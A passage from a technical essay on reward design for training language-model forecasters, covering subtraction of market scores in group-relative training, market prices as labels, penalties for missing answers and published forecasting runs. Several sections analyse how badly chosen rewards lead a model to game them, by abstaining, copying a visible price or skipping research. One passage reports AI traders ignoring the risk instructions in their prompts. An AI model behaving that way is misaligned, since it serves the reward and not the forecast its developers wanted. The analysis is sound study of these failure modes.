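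Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also keep the reward from exactly matching the log difference. If yes costs 61 cents to buy and sells for 59, reports between 59% and 61% lead to no trade, so they all earn zero.

### What trading results measure

In experiments with AI traders, profit depended heavily on things other than the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed one archive of forecasts from a Polymarket trading system with different betting rules. Betting a fixed $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting in proportion to the apparent advantage lost 55.5%, because the largest disagreements with the market included confident mistakes. A system that rejected some trades and used a quarter of the Kelly bet on the rest made 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than forecasting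 50% every time. The profitable system made only 42 trades, so luck may explain much of its return, but a reward based on these profits would have scored the same forecasts very differently depending on the betting rule.

Wang and colleagues also describe a trial in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. Each model lost between 16% and 31% of its money. The models often did not follow the risk instructions in their prompts, and only limits built into the software worked.

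Rewarding a model for picking the right side does not solve this problem either. *The Losing Winner* used reinforcement learning to train a small model to classify the next day's bitcoin market as rising, falling or flat. The model's accuracy improved, but its trading returns got worse. Accuracy counts every correct day equally, whereas a trader can lose more on one large move than they gain on many small ones.

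## What subtracting a reference score does during training

In group-relative training, the method behind most published forecasting runs, subtracting the crowd's score from the model's has no effect on what the model learns. The subtraction looks like the safest way to reward a model for beating a crowd because the model still does best by reporting its honest forecast, which isn't true of most rewards for winning or for profit.

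### Why the crowd's score cancels

Suppose a model makes four rollouts on one question and reports 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The market is at 80%, and the event happens. In GRPO, how strongly training reinforces a rollout depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average.

| Report | Plain reward | Advantage | Reward minus the market's 0.96 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.1225 | −0.21 | −0.1225 |
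| 60% | 0.84 | −0.0325 | −0.12 | −0.0325 |
| 70% | 0.91 | +0.0375 | −0.05 | +0.0375 |
| 90% | 0.99 | +0.1175 | +0.03 | +0.1175 |
| Average | 0.8725 | 0 | −0.0875 | 0 |

Taking 0.96 off every reward also takes 0.96 off the average, so the advantages stay the same. If rᵢ is a rollout's reward, r̄ the group's average and c the crowd's score, then

(rᵢ − c) − (r̄ − c) = rᵢ − r̄.

With or without the subtraction, the model learns from how each rollout compares with its other rollouts on the same question. The 70% rollout did worse than the market, but training still makes it more likely because it did better than the model's average. If the market had been at 30%, all four rollouts would have beaten it, and training would still have made the first two less likely.

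The crowd's score cancels only if it is the same for every rollout in the group. Ye and colleagues trained their AlphaBet forecaster on several dates per question, but each group contained forecasts from a single date, so a market's score would have cancelled there too. The market's score would not cancel in a group that mixed dates. Suppose one rollout forecasts 60% on 1 May, when the price is 60 cents, and another forecasts 90% on 20 May, when the price is 90 cents. If the event happens, the second rollout's plain reward is higher by 0.15, although its only advantage was later news. Subtracting each day's market score gives both rollouts zero.

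Subtracting the group's average reward does not cancel changes that go beyond subtracting a reference score. If any win over the market pays 1, the four rollouts in the table earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their advantages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75. Training then treats 50% and 70% as equally bad. Setting losses to zero has the same effect on a smaller scale. The incentives to exaggerate described in the last section therefore remain in group-relative training, while the difference score, which rewards honest forecasts, reduces to the plain score.

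Developers may still want to compute the difference to monitor training. The average of −0.0875 in the table shows that the model scored worse than the market on this question. Averaged over many questions, the difference is a better guide to progress than the raw reward, which also varies with the difficulty of each batch.

### A model's own rollouts as peers

Another relative reward would treat the rollouts as competitors and give each one a Peer score. In the example, the four Peer scores are −36.9, −12.6, +8.0 and +41.5. Each is 133 times the advantage that GRPO would compute from a log-score reward.

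The multiplier comes from comparing each rollout with the others instead of with the whole group. In a group of G rollouts,

rᵢ − (average of the other rewards) = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄).

With four rollouts, subtracting the mean log score of the other three from a rollout's log score gives 4/3 of the result of subtracting the mean of all four. The Peer score also multiplies by 100, which brings the factor to about 133. Group-relative training on the log score therefore already compares a model's attempts with each other as the Peer score would, except for the scale.

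Peer scores in a group always add up to zero, so the average reward is zero however much the model improves. The model can still learn from these scores because its better forecasts score higher on average than its worse ones. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, and a model reports 80% half the time and 60% the other half. Under the plain Brier reward, the 80% reports average 0.84 and the 60% reports average 0.80, so the model averages 0.82. If it reported 80% slightly more often, 51% of the time, its average would rise to 0.8204. Its average score against its own rollouts would stay at zero, because the other rollouts would have improved by the same amount.

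But the training algorithm samples a group of rollouts from the current model, computes their rewards, and treats the rewards of each rollout's peers, the other rollouts in the group, as constants while it adjusts the parameters. Against peers sampled from the old model, the slightly better model would average +0.0004, equal to its gain in plain score.

Subtracting the peers' average does not bias the update, because that average does not depend on the rollout's own report. It shifts the reward for every possible report by the same amount. Since the probabilities of all reports must add up to 1, training cannot make all of them more likely at once, and the effects of the shift cancel on average. GRPO's group average includes the rollout's own reward, so, as Ye and colleagues proved, the expected update for given evidence is 1 − 1/G times the update from the plain score, where G is the number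 of rollouts in the group. This factor is three quarters with four rollouts and seven eighths with eight, and a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

The same argument rules out a trick from the section on AI peers, where Clara raised her Peer score by filing a terrible forecast from a second account. A terrible rollout raises the advantages of the other rollouts on its question, whatever they reported. Its own advantage is strongly negative, so training makes reports like it less likely.

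### Training with one rollout per question

Subtracting a reference score can help when a developer samples only one rollout per question, which leaves no others to compare it with, and reinforces it in proportion to its reward. With a reward of 1 − (p − y)², almost every rollout is reinforced, and good forecasts are reinforced only slightly more than bad ones. The model still improves on average, but random variation in individual outcomes obscures most of the training signal.

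For the model that reports 80% or 60% equally often, the reward counts as a push towards 80% if the rollout reported 80%, and as a push away from it if the rollout reported 60%. As long as the amount the developer subtracts does not depend on the report, the average push is +0.02 whatever that amount is. The noise around that average varies a great deal with the amount subtracted. The last column gives the number of questions needed for the average push to equal its standard error.

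| Subtracted from the reward | If yes | If no | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,761 |
| A constant 1, leaving minus the squared error | 1 | 1 | 161 |
| The model's average reward | 0.82 | 0.82 | 80 |
| Score of a market at 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 33 |
| Score of a market at 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 92 |
| Score of a market at 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 705 |
| The model's average reward for that outcome | 0.90 | 0.50 | 16 |

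A second network can learn to predict the 0.82 from the question, but it cannot predict whether the event will happen, which causes most of the noise. If the event doesn't happen, the score of a market at 80% falls along with the model's, so subtracting it removes much of the effect of bad luck. The score of a market at 20% rises instead, so subtracting it adds noise, although the average training update is still correct. The subtraction therefore helps to the extent that the market's forecasts resemble the model's.

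Group-relative training estimates the reference score in the last row from the other rollouts, and that score works better than any of the markets in the table. But extra rollouts cost money. With eight rollouts per question, the model in the example would need about 17 questions, or 136 rollouts, to match the reliability of 33 single rollouts with the 80% market's score subtracted. Subtracting the market's score could therefore suit a developer with many resolved questions and expensive rollouts, such as those involving long web research. But most developers have only a few thousand good questions and want to learn as much as possible from each.

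Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) make the same argument about trading in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*. They trained small neural networks to decide each day whether to own Tesla shares or Bitcoin, bet against them, or stay out. The reward was the logarithm of the portfolio's growth minus the logarithm of the asset's growth, so holding the asset earned zero. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's final wealth and that of someone who bought and held the asset.

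They assumed that the agent is a price-taker, meaning its trades do not move the market. The asset's return is then the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it cannot change which strategy is best. A difference score likewise stays proper when the agent cannot affect what is subtracted, and stored market prices satisfy this condition in forecasting.

Neagu and colleagues also argue that the subtraction reduces noise without adding bias, but whether it reduces noise depends on the agent's position. When an agent owns the asset, its raw reward rises and falls with the price, while its excess return is exactly zero. When it stays out, its raw reward is zero and its excess return contains all the market's noise. When it bets against the asset, subtraction roughly doubles the swings. An agent that never bets against the asset therefore gets a less noisy reward only if it owns the asset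 more than half the time. Similarly, in the forecasting example, subtracting the market's score helps only a model that is usually close to the market.

All four algorithms they compared used the excess return, so their results do not test the argument. On Tesla, the best algorithm made 55% over the test period and the worst made 2.5%, while holding the shares made 16%.

### Dividing by the market's error

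Division does change group-relative training. The proper version of the per-question skill score subtracts the market's error and then divides by q(1 − q), where q is the market price. The subtraction cancels but the division remains, so training on this score is plain Brier training with extra weight on questions priced near 0 or 1.

If the developer divides by the market's actual squared error instead, the weight also depends on the outcome. The table shows the four rollouts' advantages, averaged over many similar questions where the market price is 80 cents and the event happens 80% of the time.

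| Report | Plain Brier reward | Divided by the market's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0525 | −2.38 |
| 60% | −0.0025 | −0.61 |
| 70% | +0.0275 | +0.75 |
| 90% | +0.0275 | +2.25 |

Reports of 70% and 90% are equally far from the truth, and plain Brier training reinforces them equally. After the division, 90% gets three times the push. (Dividing by the spread of the group's own rewards, as the original GRPO does, is a separate distortion that needs no crowd.)

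### Rewards for missing answers

Models sometimes fail to produce a usable probability because they run out of tokens, write nonsense or don't follow the required format. The developer has to choose a reward for these failures, and subtracting the market's score can make a sensible choice a bad one.

When no reference score is subtracted, it is easy to choose a reward for failing to answer. A forecaster who reports honestly never expects a squared error above 0.25, the expected error of a 50% forecast. With a reward of 1 − (p − y)², answering is therefore better than failing if the reward for failing is below 0.75. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, gives malformed answers 0, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. Afifi and colleagues gave 0.55 for not submitting.

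Suppose a developer changes the reward to the difference from the market's score but leaves the reward for a missing answer at 0. Suppose also that the fourth rollout in the earlier example gives no answer instead of reporting 90%.

| Rollout | Plain reward | Advantage | Difference from the market | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.125 | −0.21 | −0.115 |
| 60% | 0.84 | +0.215 | −0.12 | −0.025 |
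| 70% | 0.91 | +0.285 | −0.05 | +0.045 |
| No answer | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | +0.095 |

The failed rollout goes from the worst advantage to the best, because a difference of zero now means matching the market. If a model usually does worse than the market, training would teach it not to answer, just as a zero reward for abstaining would. Subtracting the market's score from the failed rollout's reward as well gives it −0.96 and restores the plain advantages. A fixed reward of −1 also works with the Brier difference, because no valid forecast can score below −1.

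The size of the penalty also affects the other rollouts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gave missing answers −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the log score, where the worst valid forecast scored about −6.9. Suppose seven rollouts each earn a log score of −0.5 and an eighth fails. The average drops to −1.44, and the other seven each get an advantage of +0.94 only because the eighth failed. This adds noise rather than bias, and it had little effect in the paper's experiment because fewer than 0.3% of the answers were unusable.

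A model can also avoid a question by giving a formally valid answer such as "Unknown". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on open-ended questions that required both an answer and a confidence. A Brier-style reward gives little incentive to guess on hard questions, because the score barely depends on whether a low-confidence answer is correct. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" responses to about 4% and raised accuracy, without worsening the Brier score on validation questions.

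### What published runs reward

Two of the best-documented runs rewarded the plain Brier score and used comparisons only to evaluate the result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, going through them once in chronological order. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was −(p − y)², or −1 for a missing answer. They compared several algorithms, including GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of rollouts (here four per question), and ReMax, which in their version subtracts a learned estimate of the reward.

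The standard form of GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division by the group's spread, the figure was 8%. They then added about 100,000 questions generated from news, along with penalties for gibberish and for switching languages. The results on the 1,265 test questions were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
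| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Training closed about two fifths of the gap in Brier score between the original model and the market.

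The trained model nevertheless made money in simulated bets against the same prices. Buying one contract on each question, on the side the model favoured, earned $52 on $433 staked, after deducting one cent per contract for costs. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A model can therefore be less accurate than the market overall and still provide useful information about some questions, even when its reward includes no comparison with the market.

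Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports a similar result for a comparison with other AI systems. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, on questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Using the stored research, the model described several scenarios for when the event might occur, and software combined these into a probability. Each update used 64 questions, with eight rollouts per question. Mantic found that eight rollouts per question were enough because two rollouts tie under the Brier score only if they report the same probability.

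Mantic trained its model on the Brier score but reported results as Metaculus Baseline scores. On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the rate at which similar questions had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points, and the model stayed below 38.6, its score with the tools before training.

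Mantic then searched for the best combination of five forecasts from different models, and found it was two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 worsened the combination most, followed by removing the trained model, while Mantic could replace the others with little or no loss. Mantic appears to have chosen this combination using the test questions, which would make it look somewhat better than it would on new ones. Even so, a reward for plain accuracy was enough to produce a model that was both accurate and different from the others.

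Other teams also reward each forecast on its own, though they choose different scores:

| Training run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | log score |
| Turtel and colleagues, comparison of scores | one of five proper scores |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | Brier score, with penalties for bad formatting |
| Afifi and colleagues | Brier score |
| Thinking Machines, training recipe | Brier score |
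| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Brier score, plus accuracy on open-ended questions |

The choice of score can affect the trained model even though the same report is best under every proper score. When Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with five different scores on the same 7,076 questions, its Brier score on new questions improved from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Training on the log score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier score and 0.110 before training. The score that performed worst puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run per score, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs, the small differences in overall accuracy varied from run to run. Still, a developer has more reason to experiment with different scores than with subtracting a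 crowd's score, because the subtraction would have left all these group-relative runs unchanged.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) rewards the research process instead of the final forecast. A second language model grades each segment of the research, using only that segment and the forecaster's beliefs at its start. These grades differ between rollouts, so they do not cancel, but they do not compare the forecaster with a market.

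No published training run appears to have used a language model's forecasting score minus the market's as the reward. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists no training signal of this kind. Companies may have tried it privately, but a team using group-relative training would have seen no benefit.

The closest published case, *Trading-R1* (2025), rewards a language model's stock trading decisions according to the stock's return minus the market's return. If a stock rises 3% while the market rises 5%, a recommendation to buy counts as wrong. This subtraction would not cancel within a group, because the correct answer now depends on whether the stock does better than the market instead of whether it rises. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also changes the correct answer, by training the model towards the market price instead of the outcome.

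## Using the crowd's forecast as the answer to be matched

Matching the market price and beating the market are different training goals. Suppose again that Clara believes an event has a 70% chance when the price is 60 cents. Under a difference score, her best report is 70%. If a developer instead treats the price as the right answer and gives a reward of −(p − q)², a report of 70% scores −0.01 and a report of 60% scores 0. The outcome doesn't affect this reward, so Clara's best report is the price, even if she has good evidence that it is wrong.

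In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) used this kind of reward with people, paying forecasters to predict another team's median forecast. They describe a forecaster who has read a useful article in an uncommon language. If she thinks the other team has missed it, she earns more by ignoring it. Their remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This remedy doesn't help a model that has found something the traders missed, because the stored price will never include it.

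The conflict disappears when prices are accurate and the model knows less than the market. The model in the earlier example, which thought a hidden price was equally likely to be 50 or 90 cents, should report 70% whether it is trying to match the price or to forecast the event. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, that squared distance from a substitute forecast is strictly proper exactly when the substitute equals the true probability on average, provided the forecaster doesn't know the substitute's value in advance.

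### One outcome or one price

The main argument for training on prices is that a single outcome is a noisy estimate of the true probability. If the true probability π is 0.7, the outcome is either 0 or 1, and its squared error as an estimate of π averages π(1 − π) = 0.21. A market price q of 60 cents has a squared error of (q − π)² = 0.01, which is 21 times smaller.

The crowd forecast's advantage over outcomes shrinks as the number of similar questions grows. Averaging the outcomes of n independent questions divides the variance of their noise by n. If the market is ten points too low on all of them, averaging does not reduce the price's error, so the outcomes are the better guide beyond 21 questions.

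Real markets differ widely in this respect. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* estimated how often events happened when their contracts traded at 75 cents on Kalshi. The last column of the table below gives the number of questions needed for the average outcome to be as close to the truth as the price.

| Subject | Events that happened | Noise of one outcome | Squared bias of the price | Questions needed |
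|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 88.6% | 0.101 | 0.0185 | about 5 |
| Weather | 69.1% | 0.214 | 0.0035 | about 61 |

These figures measure only the bias common to contracts at the same price. Individual prices can also be too high or too low, but those errors average out, as the noise in outcomes does. The shared bias remains, so a model trained on these prices would learn to forecast 75% for political events that happen 89% of the time.

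A developer could measure the bias on past questions and correct the prices before training, but one correction would not suit every subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that prices were too close to 50% in political markets and too far from it in short-term weather markets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that people who bet on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket lost money in crypto and politics but made money in sports.

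Witkowski and his co-authors found the same trade-off in data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each pair by scoring both against either outcomes or the crowd's average forecast, which they had moved away from 50% to make it more accurate. Scoring against the crowd's forecast worked slightly better with up to four questions but worse with more. With 30 questions, it identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against outcomes.

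### Training before the outcome is known

Price labels also let developers train on questions that have not resolved. For example, developers can use a question about whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030 without waiting until then. The answer also can't be in the model's training data, because it doesn't exist yet.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that the label could also be a later price. Their example is a question asked in December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, with news of a test arriving in February. If the test is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the flight has a 90% chance after a success and a 50% chance after a failure, the true chance in December is 70%. But if traders wrongly give the test only a 25% chance of success, the December price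 is 60 cents.

After the test, the price moves to 90 or 50 cents. Both prices are 20 points from the December chance of 70%, a squared distance of 0.04, but over many similar launches they average 70%. The later price is noisier than the December price but much less noisy than the outcome, and it is free of the traders' mistake about the test. With more than four such questions, it is a better label than the December price. A simulation by Lee and his co-authors produced the same ordering. Early prices had the least variance and the most bias, outcomes had the most variance and the least bias, and later prices were in between.

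Karger and colleagues proposed their method for questions that will never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. When they tested it on questions that did resolve, forecasters paid for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those paid for predicting outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

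People who are paid only to agree can also settle on an easy answer. If three forecasters win a prize for forecasting the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century, they can all say zero. A market price is a safer target because traders' earnings depend on the outcome. Lee and colleagues also suggest using a language model's later forecasts as labels where no market exists, but those labels lack that protection.

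### Levy's experiments

Amit Levy tested prices as training labels in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis written in 2025 and posted in 2026. The first experiment measured how much noisy labels impair training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, received a higher reward the closer it came to the right answer. A second copy was trained on randomised labels, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, much as a 60% event either happens or doesn't. A third was rewarded only for using the right format.

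The first copy ended up answering correctly about 75% of the time, and the third about 67.5%. With randomised labels, accuracy after 512 problems averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the noisy labels were usually no better than none. The result depended heavily on the random draws. Two early runs differed only in those draws, yet one finished close to the copy trained on true answers and the other close to the copy trained only on format.

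This experiment probably makes prices look better than they are. Its noise-free labels were exact answers, whereas a price is only an estimate. Levy also used the original version of GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's spread. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and two rollouts forecast 60% and 80%. They are equally good on average, because the 80% forecast scores 0.12 higher if the event happens and 0.28 lower if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes these two gaps the same size, so training favours 80% because it scores higher more often. If the label is always 70%, the division cannot change which forecast is closest to it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted not removing this step and said it weakened the thesis's outcome-based results.

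For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 yes/no questions with the most trading on Polymarket and had another AI system summarise the news on each. The reward was

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

with a minimum of −5. This is the average log score the model would get if the price were the true chance, and it is highest when the report equals the price. The models went through the questions once, and Levy used the last 128, which they had not seen before, to measure the result.

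| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models overtook Claude, but the score measures how close forecasts are to the same market's prices. A model with a more accurate forecast than the market's would have lost points for reporting it. With a price of 60 cents and a true chance of 70%, reporting 70% scores −0.696 and reporting 60% scores −0.673. Unlike Claude, the small models had also trained on hundreds of Polymarket prices. If most of the busiest questions had prices near zero, for instance, a model could gain a lot just by learning to give low numbers. The experiment shows that small models can learn to predict prices from short news summaries, but it does not show whether they forecast events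 better than Claude.

Larger models did not end up with better scores, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. When the summaries were longer, Claude improved much more than the trained models. The models also relied on summaries that were wrong. According to one summary, a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in time for a question to resolve yes, and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was below one cent.

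Levy also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus with old versions of Wikipedia pages as evidence. The models learned to answer 50% to everything. Levy blames noise in the outcomes, but the questions and evidence were different too. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both got clear improvements by training on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions, so outcome labels can work if there are enough of them.

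### Combining prices with outcomes

Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market, and they recommend using outcomes as well. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, provide evidence that an accurate price can still leave out useful information. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than their AI system, but the best weighted average of the two, which gave the system about a third of the weight, was more accurate than either. Training the system to match the price would have penalised the disagreements with the price that made it useful.

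One of Lee and colleagues' proposals is to keep the outcome reward and add a penalty for moving away from the price, with a smaller penalty when few people trade in the market. With squared errors, the reward is

−(p − y)² − λ(p − q)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best report is (π + λq)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the belief and the price. The penalty depends on the report, so it doesn't cancel in group-relative training as a subtracted crowd score does.

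A developer can get the same best report by blending the labels. If the label is 30% price and 70% outcome, Clara should report 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 70% = 67%. Blending adds some of the market's bias but removes about half of the outcome's noise. The table shows the expected squared error of the average label when the true chance is 70% and the price is always 60 cents.

| Similar questions | Outcomes only | Price only | 30% price, 70% outcome |
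|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | 0.1038 |
| 21 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

At 21 questions, where outcomes and prices work equally well, blending them works better than using either alone. With 1,000 questions, outcomes alone work best, and including the price only adds bias.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues tested a blend on company takeovers in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026). They inferred the market's forecast from the target company's share price, which is close to the offer when investors expect the deal to go through. This forecast made up 30% of the label when a deal was announced, falling to zero as the deal approached its resolution. They used the share price from a week after each forecast date, to give investors time to absorb the news. After fine-tuning on these labels, GPT-4o had an error of 0.151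 on 404 later deals, compared with 0.181 when the labels left out the market's forecast. The market's forecast had an error of 0.199 after a correction for its bias.

The comparison with the market might come out differently on the ordinary Brier score. The error used here is a Brier score that gives bad outcomes for shareholders the same total weight as good ones, although more than four deals in five end well. Under these weights, a forecaster who thinks a deal has the average chance of ending well gets the best expected score by reporting 50%.

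The gain from blending may also be smaller in reinforcement learning. Jajal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to write the label. If every label is 0% or 100%, the model learns to write those numbers. In reinforcement learning, the outcome determines only the reward, so the model can get a good average reward by writing 70%.

An earlier system used the crowd's forecasts to select and adjust its training examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 73,632 forecasts with reasoning and kept those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. To limit overconfidence, they discarded any that were more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast, which left 13,253, and averaged each of these with the crowd's forecast. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, a forecast of 70% became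 a training target of 65%. Because they kept only forecasts that beat the crowd, every target was closer to the outcome than the crowd's forecast was, but by no more than 7.5 points. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples, and the full system had a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149.

### When the price is in the prompt

If a model can see the price it has to match, it can get the highest possible reward by copying it. It has no reason to do research, and once every rollout copies the price, all the rewards are equal and group-relative training stops. Copying is less rewarding when the reward depends on outcomes, because the copied price is then scored on how accurate it was.

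Prices can reach the prompt by accident, for example through a news article. Levy checked 1,024 summaries and found one that contained the exact price and seven that contained numbers close to it. Four of these eight were in the experiment described above. Because the reward could not fall below −5, Levy calculated that these four summaries could change the average gap between two models over the 512 questions by at most 0.039. Even if all four were among the last 128 questions, the limit would be 0.16, less than the small models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude.

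Another ten summaries contained outdated prices. A model that sees an old price does best by estimating how far the market has moved since then. This gives it some reason to read the news, but only to find what traders have already reacted to.

Lee and colleagues also suggest deliberately giving the model the price. That makes sense with outcome labels, and it can work with a blend if the developer corrects the result. In the example with 30% price and 70% outcome, Clara sees a price of 60 cents, believes 70% and reports 67%. A developer who knows the price and the weights can recover her belief as (0.67 − 0.3 × 0.60)/0.7 = 0.70. If the label were all price, she would report 60% whatever she believed, so the developer could not recover her belief from her report.

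## What a model learns when it can see the crowd's forecast

When the training label is the market price, as in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a model that can see the price maximizes its reward by copying it. When the reward is based on outcomes, the model can score higher than it would by copying if it has information the traders don't. In practice, copying is much easier to learn than improving on the price, because it brings a larger and less noisy reward.

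### When copying is the best report

Under a proper score, the best report is the model's belief given everything it knows, including the price. The model can work out that belief by multiplying the market's odds by the strength of any evidence the traders lack. Suppose the price is 60 cents, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model finds a court filing that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. If no trader has seen the filing, the odds double to 3 to 1 and the best report is 75%. If the model has found nothing, the best report is the market's 60%, assuming that prices are accurate on average.

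Copying the price is also right if traders have already read the filing. A model that still reports 75% counts the same news twice, and its Brier score is worse than the price's by 0.0225 on average, the same amount it would have gained if the filing had been new. If such filings are new half the time, a model that can't distinguish new filings from old ones should report 67.5%, which beats the price by 0.006 on average. A model that can distinguish them gains twice as much, so half the value of the evidence comes from knowing whether the price already reflects it.

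Often a model has a rough estimate but no specific news. Suppose the price is typically five percentage points from the true chance, the model's estimate is typically ten points away, and the two errors are unrelated. The best report is then a fifth of the way from the price to the model's estimate. Reporting the model's estimate adds 0.0100 to the lowest possible Brier score, reporting the price adds 0.0025, and reporting the best mixture adds 0.0020. Copying the price therefore gives the model 94% of the improvement it could make over reporting its own estimate.

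On a difference score, the copier scores exactly zero on every question, and the best mixture averages 0.0005. Group-relative training can still reinforce copying, because the market's score cancels and a rollout that copies the price becomes more likely whenever the model's other rollouts are worse.

### Why improving on the price is hard to learn

Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 55%, and the model estimates it correctly. Reporting 55% instead of 50% gains 0.0475 if the event happens and loses 0.0525 if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0025, and the standard deviation on a single question is about 0.05, twenty times as large. It takes about 1,600 questions for the average gain to be twice its standard error.

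In general, a model that rightly disagrees with the price by d gains d² per question on average, with a standard deviation of 2d√(π(1 − π)), so it needs 16π(1 − π)/d² questions. The table compares this with learning to copy the price when the price is right and the model's own forecast of 70% is 20 points too high.

| Change in behaviour | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
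| Copy an accurate price of 50% instead of reporting 70% | 0.0400 | 0.200 | 100 |
| Correct a price of 50% to 60% | 0.0100 | 0.098 | 384 |
| Correct a price of 50% to 55% | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 1,584 |
| Correct a price of 50% to 52% | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 9,984 |

Training updates depend on the same averages that a significance test would use, so a habit whose benefit is detectable in 100 questions will form long before one that needs 1,600. Afifi and colleagues had 2,113 training questions. Even if a model could find a five-point error in every price, a single pass through that set would barely be enough to detect the benefit. If it could find such an error in only a tenth of the prices and copied the rest, it would need about 16,000 questions.

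More rollouts per question don't reduce the noise. If four rollouts report 50% and four report 55%, a single outcome determines which group scores better, and the same would be true with four hundred in each group. Questions with probabilities near 0 or 1 are less noisy. For example, correcting a price from 5% to 10% takes 576 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly calculated that a contest needs about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.02. To average an advantage that large, the agent would have to correct a 14-point error in every market price.

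Copying the market price can also keep a model from learning to forecast better. Group-relative training stops once every rollout reports the price. Even before then, a rollout that does some research and moves five points from an accurate price in a random direction scores 0.0025 worse on average than one that copies the price. Unless the research often turns up news that traders lack, training will make research less likely to affect the forecast.

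### What prompted models do with a price

The best evidence of copying comes from ForecastBench, which has tested models both with and without a market forecast in the prompt. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), gave GPT-4o's Brier scores on 296 market questions under four conditions:

| | No news | With news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market's forecast | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| With the market's forecast | 0.085 | 0.104 |

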